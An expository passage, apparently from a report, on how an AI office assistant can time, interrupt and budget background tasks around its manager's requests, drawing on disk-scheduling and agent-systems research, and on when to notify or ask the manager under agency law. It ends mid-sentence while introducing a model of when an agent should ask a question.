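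According to *Restrained Utilization of Idleness for Transparent Scheduling of Background Tasks* (Mi, Riska and colleagues, 2009), Golding and colleagues concentrated on predicting when an idle period starts and how long it will last. They searched exhaustively through combinations of start and duration policies on recordings of disk activity. A good combination was hard to find, especially when the predictors adapted as they ran.

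A simpler approach is to wait for a fixed time after requested work ends. *Idletime Scheduling with Preemption Intervals*, a dissertation on operating systems, uses short waits. Longer waits protect the user better but leave more capacity idle. In a network test, the user's traffic kept over 90% of its normal speed while background traffic took up to 80% of the connection's capacity. In a disk test, the user's reads kept 80% of their speed.

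No fixed wait suits every pattern of gaps. *Efficient Management of Idleness in Storage Systems*, a companion paper by Mi, Riska and colleagues, illustrates this with a background job that takes half as long as the average gap. When the gaps are all fairly similar in length, only 18% are shorter than the job, so a system that starts the job at once delays a request in 18% of gaps. If it first waits for as long as the job takes, it delays a request in 34%, because the wait uses up the safe part of the gap.

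When gap lengths vary widely, starting the job at once would cause a delay in 64% of gaps, because those gaps are shorter than the job. Waiting first reduces this to 15%, because most of the short gaps end during the wait and the job mainly runs in the long ones.

Long gaps may also come in runs, in which case the length of the last gap helps predict the next. A manager at a three-day conference might write only each morning and evening. After the first such day, the assistant could reasonably start its side tasks sooner on the second.

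Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem on a scale of seconds, because they must decide how long to wait after each click. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found fixed waits of 0 to 10 seconds in the official scripts for one benchmark and replaced them with a small model that monitors the screen and estimates whether it is ready. Since a page may pause halfway through loading, they trained the model on recordings in which later frames showed whether the page had finished loading or only paused. The full system, which also interrupts outdated reasoning and cancels outdated actions, cut wasted time by 53% with about the same success rate.

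The same training method can be applied to a manager, though a manager is much less predictable than a loading page. The assistant can check how long each past silence lasted and learn which signs at the time distinguished the long ones.

### From a histogram to a waiting time

Mi and colleagues designed the method in *Restrained Utilization of Idleness* for disks, where many background jobs can't stop midway. It sets both the idle wait, I, and the working time, T, which is how long the system may then spend on background jobs before it stops and stays free. The method doesn't need a theory of why requests arrive when they do.

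A request can be delayed only if the gap before it lasts between I and I + T. In a shorter gap, the system does not start any background work, and in a longer one, it finishes that work before the request arrives. If a request arrives during background work, the system finishes the job in progress, starts no others and then handles the request.

The system starts with a histogram of past gaps and uses it to calculate what share were no longer than any given length. The user sets D, the acceptable average slowdown. If D is 0.07, the average response may take 7% longer than it would without background work.

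Let R be the normal response time, from the arrival of a request to its completion, and W the mean delay when a background job gets in the way. If this happens in a share E of gaps, the average response time rises from R to R + EW. The slowdown is then EW/R, and setting it equal to D gives

E = D·R/W.

E is the share of gaps that may end in a delayed request. The formula assumes that each busy spell contains about the same number of requests and that all of them start equally late.

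The system then looks for two gap lengths whose shares in the histogram differ by E. The shorter length is the idle wait, and the difference between the two lengths is the working time. Several pairs usually qualify, and each is meant to keep the slowdown within the limit.

To choose among the pairs, the system estimates how much background work each would complete in an average gap. If the work is limited, the system picks the shortest idle wait that leaves enough room for it, so that the work gets done soon. If the work is unlimited, as with a continuous scan for disk errors, it picks the pair that would complete the most.

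If no pair has a working time long enough for one background job, the method raises E in small steps until a job fits, so that some background work still gets done. It then uses only a share E/E′ of the gaps that last long enough, where E′ is the raised value. If E is 0.1 and E′ is 0.15, for example, the system works in two-thirds of those gaps. This keeps the average delay close to the original limit.

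The user can also raise D when background work becomes urgent. Mi and colleagues give the example of flash memory that has run out of erased cells. It can't store anything new until it erases some, so it has to do that even if this delays requests.

### Simulations and a Linux test

Mi and colleagues simulated the method on recordings of real disk activity, with a limit of 7% on the slowdown. They reported detailed results for a video recorder and an email server. The video recorder's idle gaps were fairly similar in length, while the email server had many very short gaps and a few very long ones. The table shows the average slowdown for different amounts of background work.

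| Background work, relative to requested work | Slowdown, video recorder | Slowdown, email server |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Unlimited | 7.0% | 3.9% |

In the three limited cases, both systems completed all the background work. With unlimited work, the video recorder did nearly twice as much background work as requested work, and the email server did about six times as much. The video recorder waited 8 milliseconds and then worked for up to 27. The email server waited 166 milliseconds, but a gap that had already lasted that long was likely to last much longer, so the server then worked for up to 8.4 seconds.

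Starting background work immediately slowed requests by more than 10% on both systems. Waiting a fixed 6 milliseconds, the average length of a background job, kept the delay low in several cases, but the delay exceeded the limit when there was a lot of background work or the gaps between requests varied widely.

In one case, the video recorder slowed by 8.3%, which was more than the method's own limit. Background jobs made up 90% of requested work, and the store where they waited held only 16. Because the store was full, the video recorder also lost 23% of the jobs, and the email server lost 48%. Mi and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic, which doesn't guarantee the best answer.

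Mi and colleagues also built the method into the Linux operating system and set a stricter limit of 1%. They tested it on two kinds of work with almost the same average gap, about 130 milliseconds, so an assistant that knew only the average would have treated them alike. While the computer played a film, the gaps were regular, and the method set a wait of 1 millisecond followed by up to 90 milliseconds of work. While the computer compiled the Linux kernel, nearly 60% of the gaps lasted only 10 to 20 milliseconds and the rest were long. For this case the method set a wait of 76 milliseconds followed by up to 28 milliseconds of work. They also measured many other combinations of waiting and working times, and in both tests the method's pair was among the best.

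### An hour of silence in the office

Suppose the office assistant's record shows that half of its idle gaps last less than 10 minutes, 70% less than 30, 80% less than 60 and 90% less than 180. If the longest tenth are mostly nights of about 16 hours, the average gap is two hours. The chance of a request during the first 40 minutes is then 28% under the constant-rate model, but 73% based on the record.

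The next table shows how the risk from the update changes with the length of the silence, assuming gap lengths are spread evenly within each range.

| Silence before the update starts | Share of gaps that last this long | Chance of a request during the update | Expected extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% | 21.7 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 53% | 13.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30% | 36% | 8.5 minutes |
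| 60 minutes | 20% | 17% | 3.3 minutes |

The manager accepts a slowdown of 20%, so D is 0.2. A normal response takes 10 minutes, and a request that arrives during a 40-minute side task waits 20 minutes on average. E is therefore 0.2 × 10/20 = 0.1, so the assistant may delay a request in one gap out of ten.

The share of completed gaps rises from 70% to 80% between 30 and 60 minutes. The assistant could therefore wait 30 minutes and work for 30, but that's too short for the update. The share rises from 80% to 90% between 60 and 180 minutes, so the assistant could also wait an hour and then work for up to two, which is ample time for the update.

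If the assistant has a steady supply of 40-minute tasks, this second choice yields an average of about 20 minutes of side work per gap. The 80% of gaps that end within an hour contribute nothing. The 10% that last over three hours provide 120 minutes each, or 12 minutes averaged over all gaps, and those that end between one and three hours add about 8 more.

A more detailed record could allow a shorter wait. If gap lengths were spread evenly within each range, the assistant could start after about 34 minutes and still have 40 minutes to work. Starting then would complete less side work in total, but the method selects the shorter wait if the update is the only task.

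Waiting until a gap has lasted an hour also saves more time than it loses. Only one gap in five lasts that long, so on average the assistant goes through four shorter ones first. Those gaps, the requests between them and the hour itself take about two and a half hours in total. At the earlier estimate of 0.95 minutes of waiting for each hour with the old version, the postponement adds about 2.5 minutes of waiting, but it reduces the expected extra wait from the installation by 18 minutes.

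Shorter or more urgent tasks justify a shorter wait. If the assistant's tasks took 10 minutes instead of 40, the mean delay would be about 5 minutes and E would rise to 0.4. The assistant could then start after 10 minutes of silence and work until the silence had lasted three hours. For an urgent security patch, the manager might accept a slowdown of 40%. That would double E to 0.2, and the assistant could start the patch after 30 minutes of silence.

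At the limit, however, nine busy spells in ten start on time and the tenth starts about 20 minutes late, so the manager won't experience a steady 20% slowdown. In the disk simulations, background work noticeably affected only about 1% of requests on the video recorder and almost none on the email server, but those background jobs took only milliseconds. Mi and colleagues expected worse delays for the slowest requests when a background task takes seconds to undo, such as powering down a disk, and left that case to future work. A 40-minute update in an office where requests take 10 minutes is closer to that case than to the millisecond jobs.

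### Where the record misleads

The recording from the video recorder contains 38,832 requests in 40 minutes. A manager who writes ten times each working day would take about 15 years to send that many. After two days, the assistant has about 20 gaps, of which perhaps two lasted between one and three hours. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, so the calculated limit of one delay in ten gaps is unreliable. After a month and 200 gaps, the range would narrow to between 6% and 15% if the proportion stayed the same. Until then, the assistant could use a cautious default from the manager or from similar offices.

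The shortage gets worse if the assistant keeps separate histograms for different times of day, but it has good reason to do so, because a single histogram mixes nights with afternoons. At three in the afternoon, a silence that has lasted an hour may end at any moment. A silence that begins when the manager goes home will probably last until morning, so the assistant hardly needs to wait at all. But with ten gaps a day, it might take weeks to collect enough from early afternoons alone. The assistant can use the solution in Priorities here too, starting with all weekdays together and separating them as the record grows.

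Habits also change. To test the effect of this, Mi and colleagues split the email server's recording in two and applied settings from the first 12 hours to the rest. The average gap fell from 159 milliseconds in the first half to 104 in the second. With unlimited background work, requests slowed by 8.4%, above the limit of 7%, compared with 5.9% when the settings came from the second half. Mi and colleagues consider this error small, and for a disk it probably is. A manager's habits can change more abruptly, for example when a colleague resigns or a big client complains, and using the old record may then be worse than having none. Giving recent gaps more weight helps the assistant adapt but leaves less data behind each estimate.

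The assistant can also cause the manager's habits to change. If it is often busy at three in the afternoon, the manager may learn to write at two or do the job without it. The record then shows few requests at three, which seems to confirm that three is a good time for side tasks. A longer record won't correct the mistake, because the manager's unsent requests never appear in it.

The record also lacks needs that have never arisen. A month of gaps will probably include no emergency like the fraudulent payment, and if it did, the method would count that emergency as one request among many. The manager therefore still has to allow for emergencies separately.

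## Keeping side tasks interruptible and capacity in reserve

However well the office assistant times its side tasks, some requests will arrive during one. How long the manager waits then depends on how soon the assistant can stop and whether it still has the memory, processor time and quota the request needs.

### Finding places to stop

In engineering, *preemption* means stopping one task to make way for a more important one. Few tasks can be stopped at every moment, but most long tasks have many points where stopping does no harm. Suppose the installer spends 37 of the update's 40 minutes unpacking files, checking them and converting the assistant's notes to a new format, all in a separate folder. The old version can keep answering requests during that time, and the installer can pause between any two files. Only the last three minutes, when the new program replaces the old one, cannot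 be interrupted. The expected extra wait then falls from 6.0 minutes to about two seconds.

This arrangement needs disk space for two versions. If a request changes some notes before the switch, the installer also has to convert those notes again.

Actions outside the machine are harder to interrupt, because returning to a saved state doesn't undo them. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state that it can return to. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent authorises payment to a supplier. If the agent goes back to the checkpoint to compare another supplier, its restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

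Zheng and colleagues therefore use trusted software around the agent to keep a record that the agent can't change. If the restored agent asks for approval again, the software reuses the school's earlier approval. Before letting the agent go back, the software also works out which ways of finishing the task would still obey the rules, and it refuses if there are none.

*Richard* (2026) describes a simpler precaution in a voice assistant for phones. Cancelling a background task doesn't undo what the task has already written to other services, so the assistant keeps the records of interrupted tasks and avoids repeating those writes automatically. The office assistant can do the same when it emails an outside archive to ask for missing files. It should note that it is about to send the email, send it, and then note that it has sent it. If an interruption leaves only the first note, the assistant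 has to check its sent mail before trying again. It doesn't need these precautions when reading last year's reports, because reading a page twice does no damage.

Sometimes the manager's message is about the side task, such as an instruction to leave a certain folder alone. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six strong language models on long web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew an instruction partway through. The models still had difficulty handling these changes. It is safer for the assistant to stop at the next safe point and read the message than to adjust the task while it runs.

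### What stopping costs

Saving and loading take time, which limits how finely a task can be divided. Suppose the assistant saves after every piece and each save takes five seconds. Dividing 40 minutes of work into one-minute pieces adds about three minutes of saving, while ten-second pieces add 20 minutes.

Splitting a side task into short pieces also can't reduce the wait below the time the assistant needs to switch to the request. If switching takes 70 seconds, a request that arrives during a one-minute piece waits 100 seconds on average, and one that arrives during a ten-second piece waits 75 seconds on average.

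*Serve Now or Improve Later?* (Wei, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the 70 seconds in agents that improve themselves on the same graphics processors they use to answer users. Starting the answering program from nothing, a cold start, took 70.0 seconds. Waking a program that had stayed in memory, a warm start, took 0.49 seconds. Saving the progress of a small training job took only 0.07 seconds, so nearly all the delay from an interruption came from getting ready to answer again.

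A warm start requires memory, though. The sleeping program kept 3.7 gigabytes on the graphics processor, and its use of main memory rose from 4.8 to 11.2 gigabytes. On a small office machine, the side task or the next request may need that space.

With a cold start, it can be better to leave a short gap unused. In one scenario that Wei and colleagues simulated, an improvement needed 30 seconds of work. One policy began it in an 80-second gap, where the agent could work for only five seconds because it needed the rest of the gap to get ready again. It finished the other 25 seconds in the next, longer gap. A policy that waited for the longer gap finished five seconds later but used 70 fewer seconds of computing because it avoided one cold start. With a warm start, both policies finished the work in the first gap.

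Such planning seldom mattered. It beat a simpler rule in only 91 of 1,920 scenarios. The simpler rule counted all the costs but didn't compare different ways of dividing the work. Those 91 scenarios all had cold starts. The average gain was about 1%. An assistant that can wake quickly therefore doesn't need an elaborate plan for dividing its work.

An agent that knows when a request will come can get ready early. Wei and colleagues tested this with two graphics processors, one answering users while the other trained a model. When a burst of requests arrived, 65% missed a two-second deadline if the second processor kept training. If it began switching to requests when the burst started, it was ready 35 seconds later and 44% missed the deadline. With 90 seconds' notice, none missed it, but the training job completed only 32 steps instead of 579. An assistant that sees from the calendar that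 a meeting ends at four should start wrapping up its side task shortly before then, but no earlier than necessary.

### An agent that trains on the processor it answers with

*LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines these choices in a system for agents that learn on a user's own computer. The computer has one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the language model fills about 13.5 of them. The same processor generates answers for the user and runs three kinds of side task. The first is judging, in which the model uses the user's next message to assess whether its last answer helped. The second is training, which adjusts a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The third is refreshing stored calculations that a new adapter has made out of date.

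Requests always go first. When none is waiting, LOCAL starts a piece of background work only if it meets two conditions:

memory needed + memory reserve ≤ free memory

longest uninterruptible stretch + safety margin ≤ background window

The background window is a cautious limit on how long the processor may be unable to switch to a request, and the safety margin is 0.05 seconds. If a program has set a deadline for its next step, the whole piece of work must also finish before then.

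The second condition limits only the time to the next stopping point, so a long training job can start if it can stop often enough. LOCAL therefore doesn't need an accurate forecast of the next request, and if it underestimates how long a piece will take, the error affects only that piece. It updates its time estimates after each piece, giving the latest measurement a weight of 20%. Until it has measured judging or training at least once, it starts that kind of work only after the user's turn is over.

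A graphics processor can't safely abandon a calculation halfway, so training stops only at set points, such as the end of a small step or of an adapter update. When a request arrives, LOCAL signals the training job, which finishes its current phase and releases the processor. Requests use the last finished adapter until a new one is complete, so an interruption never leaves the user with a half-trained model.

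Liu and colleagues tested LOCAL on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The 95th-percentile queue wait, which only 5% of requests exceeded, was 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds when the processor took all work in order of arrival. LOCAL still completed 34 rounds of background training, more than the 21 completed by a scheduler that gave each type of work a regular turn.

Another experiment measured the effect of interruptible training alone.

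| Work on the processor | 95th-percentile queue wait |
|---|---|
| Requests only | 0.002 seconds |
| Requests and judging | 1.4 seconds |
| With training that can't be interrupted | 4.1 seconds |
| With interruptible training | 2.7 seconds |

Interruption removed about half of the delay that training had added. The 95th-percentile time to the first word of an answer fell from 4.2 to 2.7 seconds, but the system completed 272 training steps per hour instead of 347, a loss of 21.6%. This is probably a good tradeoff for an assistant that talks to its user, but someone who needs the training finished by morning might prefer to run it in longer pieces at night.

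The remaining delay came mostly from work that was still hard to interrupt. In the comparison of schedulers, judging accounted for 69% of the time requests spent waiting in LOCAL, and training for 19%, so dividing the training more finely would have gained little. Most experiments used only 24 tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between the schedulers are large.

Liu and colleagues also tried a cruder design, in which the program that answers requests pauses while the model trains, then resumes. Each round took about 12 seconds, and the 95th-percentile wait was 8.4 seconds even when requests had priority.

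### Putting requests first

LOCAL serves one user with one kind of request. A machine with several agents needs more levels of priority. *Superfluid* (Rathnayaka, Manchanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs language models on a user's own machines and sorts requests into four classes: interactive, completion, agent and background. If an interactive request arrives when every slot is busy, the program stops the lowest-class job and puts it back in the queue. When that job resumes, the program replays the words the job had already produced, and the job continues exactly as it would have without the interruption.

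Superfluid also limits the input reading in each step to about half a second while an interactive request is waiting or a place is free. When no request could join, it uses longer steps, which are more efficient. It writes every word to a permanent log before showing it to the user, so a conversation can continue after a crash.

In a test on a laptop-class Apple processor, a user sent a message while eight agents were busy. Superfluid produced the first word of its answer in 1.5 or 2.0 seconds, depending on the software that ran the model. Three other servers, which queued the message behind the agents' work, took between 291 and 612 seconds. Superfluid's developers ran the test, but a gap this wide doesn't depend on small details of the set-up. In a test of raw speed with a single request, Superfluid was as fast as one of those servers, so its priorities barely slowed it when no other requests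 were competing.

Exact resumption restores only what the model was writing. If the manager edits a spreadsheet while the assistant's analysis of it is on hold, the analysis will resume with the old figures. Before continuing, the assistant should check whether its sources have changed.

*AgentRM* (She, 2026) cites a bug report in which background tasks took every available slot and blocked a user's message for more than six hours. In another, agents that had finished their work held their slots for over 11 minutes. AgentRM uses three queues, for user messages, tasks that agents give to other agents, and background work such as maintenance. Every task starts in the top queue, and the scheduler moves it down as it uses more time and resources, so a short side task can at first compete with the manager's messages. Superfluid avoids this when whoever sets up the system, rather than the agent,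 fixes each program's class.

AgentRM reduced the 95th-percentile delay by 86% in a simulation in which 30% of the tasks hung (stopped making progress without ending). In a simulation of heavy load, it only halved the delay, from 640 to 323 seconds, and 269 of the 280 tasks still lagged by more than 30 seconds. A plain priority queue did no better than first-come-first-served in either case. Much of AgentRM's advantage seems to have come from a program that checked for hung tasks every five seconds and retried or ended them. The simulation was set up so that half of the retries succeeded, which may be optimistic. Even so, a side task that hangs never reaches its next stopping point, so the office assistant needs a time limit that another program enforces.

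### Making sure that side tasks run at all

Under strict priority, a side task may never run if requests keep coming. Operating systems deal with this by *ageing*, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits. In Superfluid, a waiting job moves up one class per period. If the period were an hour, a background job could rise through the three classes above it in three hours and would then compete with the user's messages.

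The office assistant should use ageing only for some tasks. Sorting notes becomes more useful as the notes pile up, and a security patch may become urgent enough to go ahead of routine requests. A draft for Tuesday's meeting has no value on Wednesday, so the task should expire rather than gain priority. For most upkeep, the manager could cap ageing one priority level below requests and have the assistant ask for a convenient time if a task has waited several days.

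A cap on side work can keep an agent from using up its tokens during a quiet night. Priority wouldn't prevent this, because it only decides which waiting job runs next. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running agent that can schedule its own work sessions. By default, each hour it may run at most 20 self-started cycles of work and use at most 500,000 tokens. Once it reaches either limit, it skips further jobs until the hour has passed. The paper reports on one agent with one user over 23 days and doesn't compare caps, so the numbers are only a starting point. An hourly cap also needs a weekly one, because 500,000 tokens an hour comes to 84 million a week.

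### An agent that can run many copies

If the manager writes to a cloud agent during a side task, a second copy of the agent can answer while the first keeps working, so there might seem to be no scheduling problem. There is good evidence that this takes little processor time. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured customer-service agents on Amazon's AgentCore platform. At each step, the agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for the language model and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. At that rate, 1,000 conversations keep 2 to 15 processor cores busy. In a simulation where 64 conversations shared one environment, 99% of the replies were delayed by at most 40 milliseconds.

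But copies need more than processor time. AgentCore reserves a separate environment with its own memory for each conversation, even while the agent is waiting for the model. Each environment also counts towards the customer's account-wide limit of 5,000 active sessions, or 2,500 in most regions. Sreenivasa found that a conversation lasted 33 seconds on average, but its environment stayed reserved for another 15 minutes unless the client closed it. Leaving sessions open multiplied the number of reserved environments by 28. An agent that starts copies for side tasks should therefore close each copy's session as soon as its task is finished.

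Copies also share limits on how fast they may call a model. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 coding agents at once on a single access key. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the service had enough capacity to run all 11 one after another. According to the paper, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

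They then tested the problem on a simulated service. Five uncoordinated agents all finished, but with ten or more, between 72% and 100% failed. A program that coordinated their calls reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 18%. Retrying failed calls made the biggest difference, and limiting the number of simultaneous calls was not enough by itself. If the manager's copy shares a key with several side tasks, its call may be the one that fails. She cites a similar case, in which one agent's runaway loop used up a rate limit and blocked every other agent in the system.

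Running more copies of an agent doesn't increase the weekly token allowance or the office's budget. Ten copies doing background research can use as much of either in an hour as one copy would in ten hours. Copies can also lock files that other copies need.

The agent's own state is the hardest thing for its copies to share. Suppose one copy is tidying the assistant's notes when another learns that the manager no longer wants morning meetings. If the first copy saves its version last, it may erase the new preference. The rule in LOCAL helps here too. Copies that answer requests use the last finished version of the notes until the tidied version is complete. The assistant must also add any changes made during the tidying. An update raises the same problem if all the copies run from the same program files.

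The objection holds for a cloud agent that only reads, has its own rate limit and has plenty of tokens left. Its principal will hardly notice a background search, so the agent can decide mainly by whether the search is worth the tokens. The objection fails for the office assistant, whose one machine has room for only one model, and for any task that changes the agent itself.

### Why a few free places help

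An agent that can do several tasks at once can still keep people waiting if it fills all its capacity with side tasks. Suppose an agent serves an office and can run four tasks at once. The staff send two requests an hour, at random times, and each takes half an hour on average. The agent also has an endless supply of side tasks, which take the same average time and can't be interrupted. Waiting requests start before new side tasks. If the agent always runs four tasks, each new request has to wait for one to finish.

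If the agent starts a side task only when that leaves one place free, three places are always busy. Requests arrive and fill the fourth at two an hour, and when all four are busy, jobs finish at eight an hour. All four places are therefore busy with nobody waiting a quarter as often as one place is free. Each additional request in the queue is again a quarter as likely, so all four places are busy 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3 as often as one is free. The chance that a new request finds every place busy is therefore (1/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 25%.

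The table gives the results for each size of reserve, assuming that the lengths of jobs follow an exponential distribution.

| Places kept free | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests | Places doing side work, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 minutes | 3.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.5 minutes | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8% | 46 seconds | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 19 seconds | 0.6 |
| 4 (no side tasks) | 2% | 12 seconds | 0 |

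Keeping one place free cuts waiting by three-quarters and side work by a quarter. A request then waits only if another request has already taken the free place, which is uncommon when requests are few. Keeping each further place free reduces side work by a similar amount but saves less waiting.

Ordinary requests can also fill the places that an emergency would need. Suppose the agent keeps two places free of side tasks and reserves one for emergencies only. An emergency will then almost never wait, but the share of ordinary requests that have to wait rises from 8% to 33%. The office would need a good reason to accept this, such as frequent alarms that nobody else can handle.

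Where it is possible, preempting side tasks works better than keeping places free for requests. If side tasks could stop at once, the agent could fill every free place with them, and a request would wait only if four others were already in progress, which happens 2% of the time. Side tasks would still use three places on average. Real tasks take time to stop and restart, so the actual result lies between this and the result of keeping places free. The office assistant has only one place and could do no side tasks if it kept that place free, so it has to rely entirely on being able to stop them.

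A reserve can grow and shrink with demand. Wei and colleagues gave background work a fixed share of a graphics processor while requests rose from 4 to 40 a second and fell again. Of the shares they tried, only those of 10% or less kept late or failed requests below 1% in every test. At 50%, between 38% and 84% of requests were late or failed. A controller that expanded background work in quiet periods and cut it back during bursts completed 2.7 to 2.9 times as much background work as the best fixed share, with no late requests.

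Stopping a side task frees its slot but doesn't bring back the tokens or money it has spent, so the agent has to reserve enough for its principal's requests in advance. Suppose the office assistant has ten million tokens a week, and unused tokens expire on Friday night. In the busiest week so far, the manager's requests used eight million, or 1.6 million per working day. On Monday morning, the assistant should keep eight million in reserve and spend at most two million on side tasks. If four million are left on Thursday evening, it can keep 1.6 million for Friday and spend 2.4 million overnight. After the manager goes home on Friday, it can use nearly everything that remains, keeping a little for any emergency before the reset.

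## What to tell the principal, and when

The manager has no way of knowing that the office assistant has chosen a time for its update, found places where it can pause and kept some capacity free. If a message sent just after six gets no reply, the manager can't tell an update from a crash, and might switch the machine off halfway through the installation. A short notice would prevent this. But every notice takes some of the manager's attention, so the assistant has to decide which side tasks to mention, and when.

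### What a notice should contain

A useful notice lets the principal decide whether the task should go ahead and how to plan around it. It includes what the task is, whom it benefits, when it will start and the latest it could finish. It also includes how soon the agent can stop, what would be lost by stopping, which resources the task uses, anything that will be different afterwards, and how to forbid the task.

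For the update that can pause during its first 37 minutes, the assistant could write:

> A security update will start today at 6:00 pm and finish by 6:50 pm unless a long request delays it. It closes a hole that could let intruders read the office's files, and should also make crashes rarer. The assistant will keep answering you, except for about three minutes near the end. If you cancel before that interruption, you lose only some machine time. After that, going back to the old version takes about five minutes. The update needs 4 GB of disk space for a week and uses no tokens. Permissions stay the same, and the vendor lists no changes to letters or the calendar. You can forbid the update by pressing Cancel. The separate stop control works even when the assistant can't reply.

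The latest finishing time is more useful to the manager than the average. If the update usually takes 40 minutes but sometimes takes 50, a manager who needs the assistant for a call at 6:45 should know that it could take 50.

The sentence about changes is the hardest to get right, because the assistant must rely on the vendor's description of the new version. If checks after installation reveal a change the vendor didn't describe, such as a command that now has a different effect, the assistant should send a second notice. Naming the beneficiary, though it may seem pointless for a security patch, would expose a task that mainly serves the vendor, which the duty of loyalty forbids.

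### The legal duty to inform

Human agents have a legal duty to disclose what they do. Section 8.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, covers the duty to give the principal material information. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires agents to use "ordinary diligence" to keep their principals informed of what they do as agents. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Duties of Agents and Principals* describes the duty as covering all material facts that affect the principal's interests.

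The Restatement's rule on consent gives a workable test of which facts matter. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, but only if the agent first discloses every fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The agent need not disclose facts the principal already has or doesn't want. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

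Suppose the assistant wants to use the office's tokens to gather data for its vendor. An agent needs the principal's consent to use the principal's property for a third party's purposes. If the assistant asked, "May I do some routine maintenance tonight?", a yes wouldn't count as consent, because the manager couldn't tell who would benefit.

Permission can also end between the notice and the task. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If a client moves a deadline to seven this evening, the assistant shouldn't rely on the manager's earlier approval of an update at six. A principal can revoke authority at any time, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A message the assistant doesn't read until the update is over may come too late, so the assistant's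 notice should mention the separate stop control.

These rules don't bind software, but they can guide the people who design and deploy it. Riedl and Desai use "disclosure" mainly to mean telling third parties whom the agent represents. The assistant would have to tell an outside archive this when asking it for missing files.

In an article on agency law and AI, Kolt (2026) counts unequal information among the central problems of AI agents. Kolt doubts that monitoring will be enough when agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Advance notices help because the manager can refuse one task more easily than reconstruct a night's work. But the notices come from an agent whose work the manager can't fully observe, so somebody still has to check whether they are true.

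### Announcing a window in advance

IT departments often announce a maintenance window, a period set aside for work that may disrupt a service. An internet provider might choose Sunday night, when few people are online, and tell its customers beforehand so they can prepare.

A warning is useful even if it doesn't change how the work is done. Suppose the assistant installs the 40-minute update during the day and can't interrupt it, but an hour's warning lets the manager bring forward half of the requests that would have arrived during the installation. The chance of a clash then falls from 28% to 15%, and the expected extra wait falls from 6.0 minutes to 3.2.

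A regular window also spares the manager repeated decisions, because one approval covers every Sunday night. But it has to be long enough for the slowest job, and a manager who plans around a two-hour window loses time if the assistant needs only 40 minutes. An urgent security patch also can't wait for Sunday. In a small firm, arranging windows can be more trouble than installing updates by hand. An assistant reduces that trouble, since it can write its own notices and nobody has to work a night shift.

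### Logging, notifying or asking first

If the assistant did ten side tasks a day and the manager spent a minute reading about each, the reading would take over 40 hours a year. For many tasks, it is better to record the task in a log that the manager can consult. The other choices are to notify the manager without waiting for a reply, or to ask and wait.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, treats staying silent, asking, offering help and acting as options in a single decision. The agent weighs the benefit to the task and to the user's long-term interests against drawbacks such as interruption. Staying silent also has value, because the agent may learn something while it waits.

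This framework treats permission separately. The agent records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and changes that record only after verifying that the user has given, changed or withdrawn consent. A manager who has ignored ten notices about new data sources hasn't authorised the eleventh. The agent can therefore use a notice such as "starting at six unless you object" for tasks within its mandate, but it can't treat silence as permission to go beyond it.

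A rough calculation is enough for a task that the mandate already covers. Suppose that reading a notice is as much of a burden to the manager as waiting one minute, and answering a question is as much of a burden as waiting five. Warning the manager about the undivided daytime update saves 2.8 minutes of expected waiting, so the notice is worth sending. The update causes only 16 seconds of expected waiting at night, and the version that can pause causes about two seconds, so a warning about either delay can't justify the burden of reading it. If the manager has to read about either one at all, the notice should appear somewhere the manager will look anyway.

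Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a refusal, multiplied by the harm the refusal would prevent, outweighs the interruption and the delay to the task. Suppose the assistant may delete files to free disk space, and the manager has a 2% chance of still needing last year's reports. If replacing them would take 20 hours, the expected loss from deleting them is 24 minutes, so a question that takes five minutes of the manager's time is worthwhile. If the assistant instead moves the reports to a folder that it empties after 30 days, and restoring them takes two minutes, the expected loss is about two seconds, so it doesn't need to ask.

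That second figure assumes that the manager finds out about the folder within 30 days. Otherwise the manager can't restore anything from it, and the deletion becomes as permanent as the first one. The agent therefore often needs to tell its principal about a reversible task even when the task causes no delay, though the notice can wait for a weekly summary.

### Whether to ask or keep looking

Sometimes the assistant has permission for a task but lacks a piece of information. It may be preparing a budget comparison without knowing whether the manager wants the figures before or after tax. It can ask, or it can look for the answer in earlier reports.

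*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice mathematically. In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing answer. It can also submit a question, which stays open while the agent continues. The human is free each period with probability a, and when free can answer one question. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

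The model has four costs. Each period before the task is complete costs w, each search costs c, each question costs κ for the interruption, and each answer costs η for the human's time. Let p be the chance that the answer is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

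If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after five failures the chance is only about 2%. Suppose the agent has no other work left and has already asked. It should search again while the human is unavailable if

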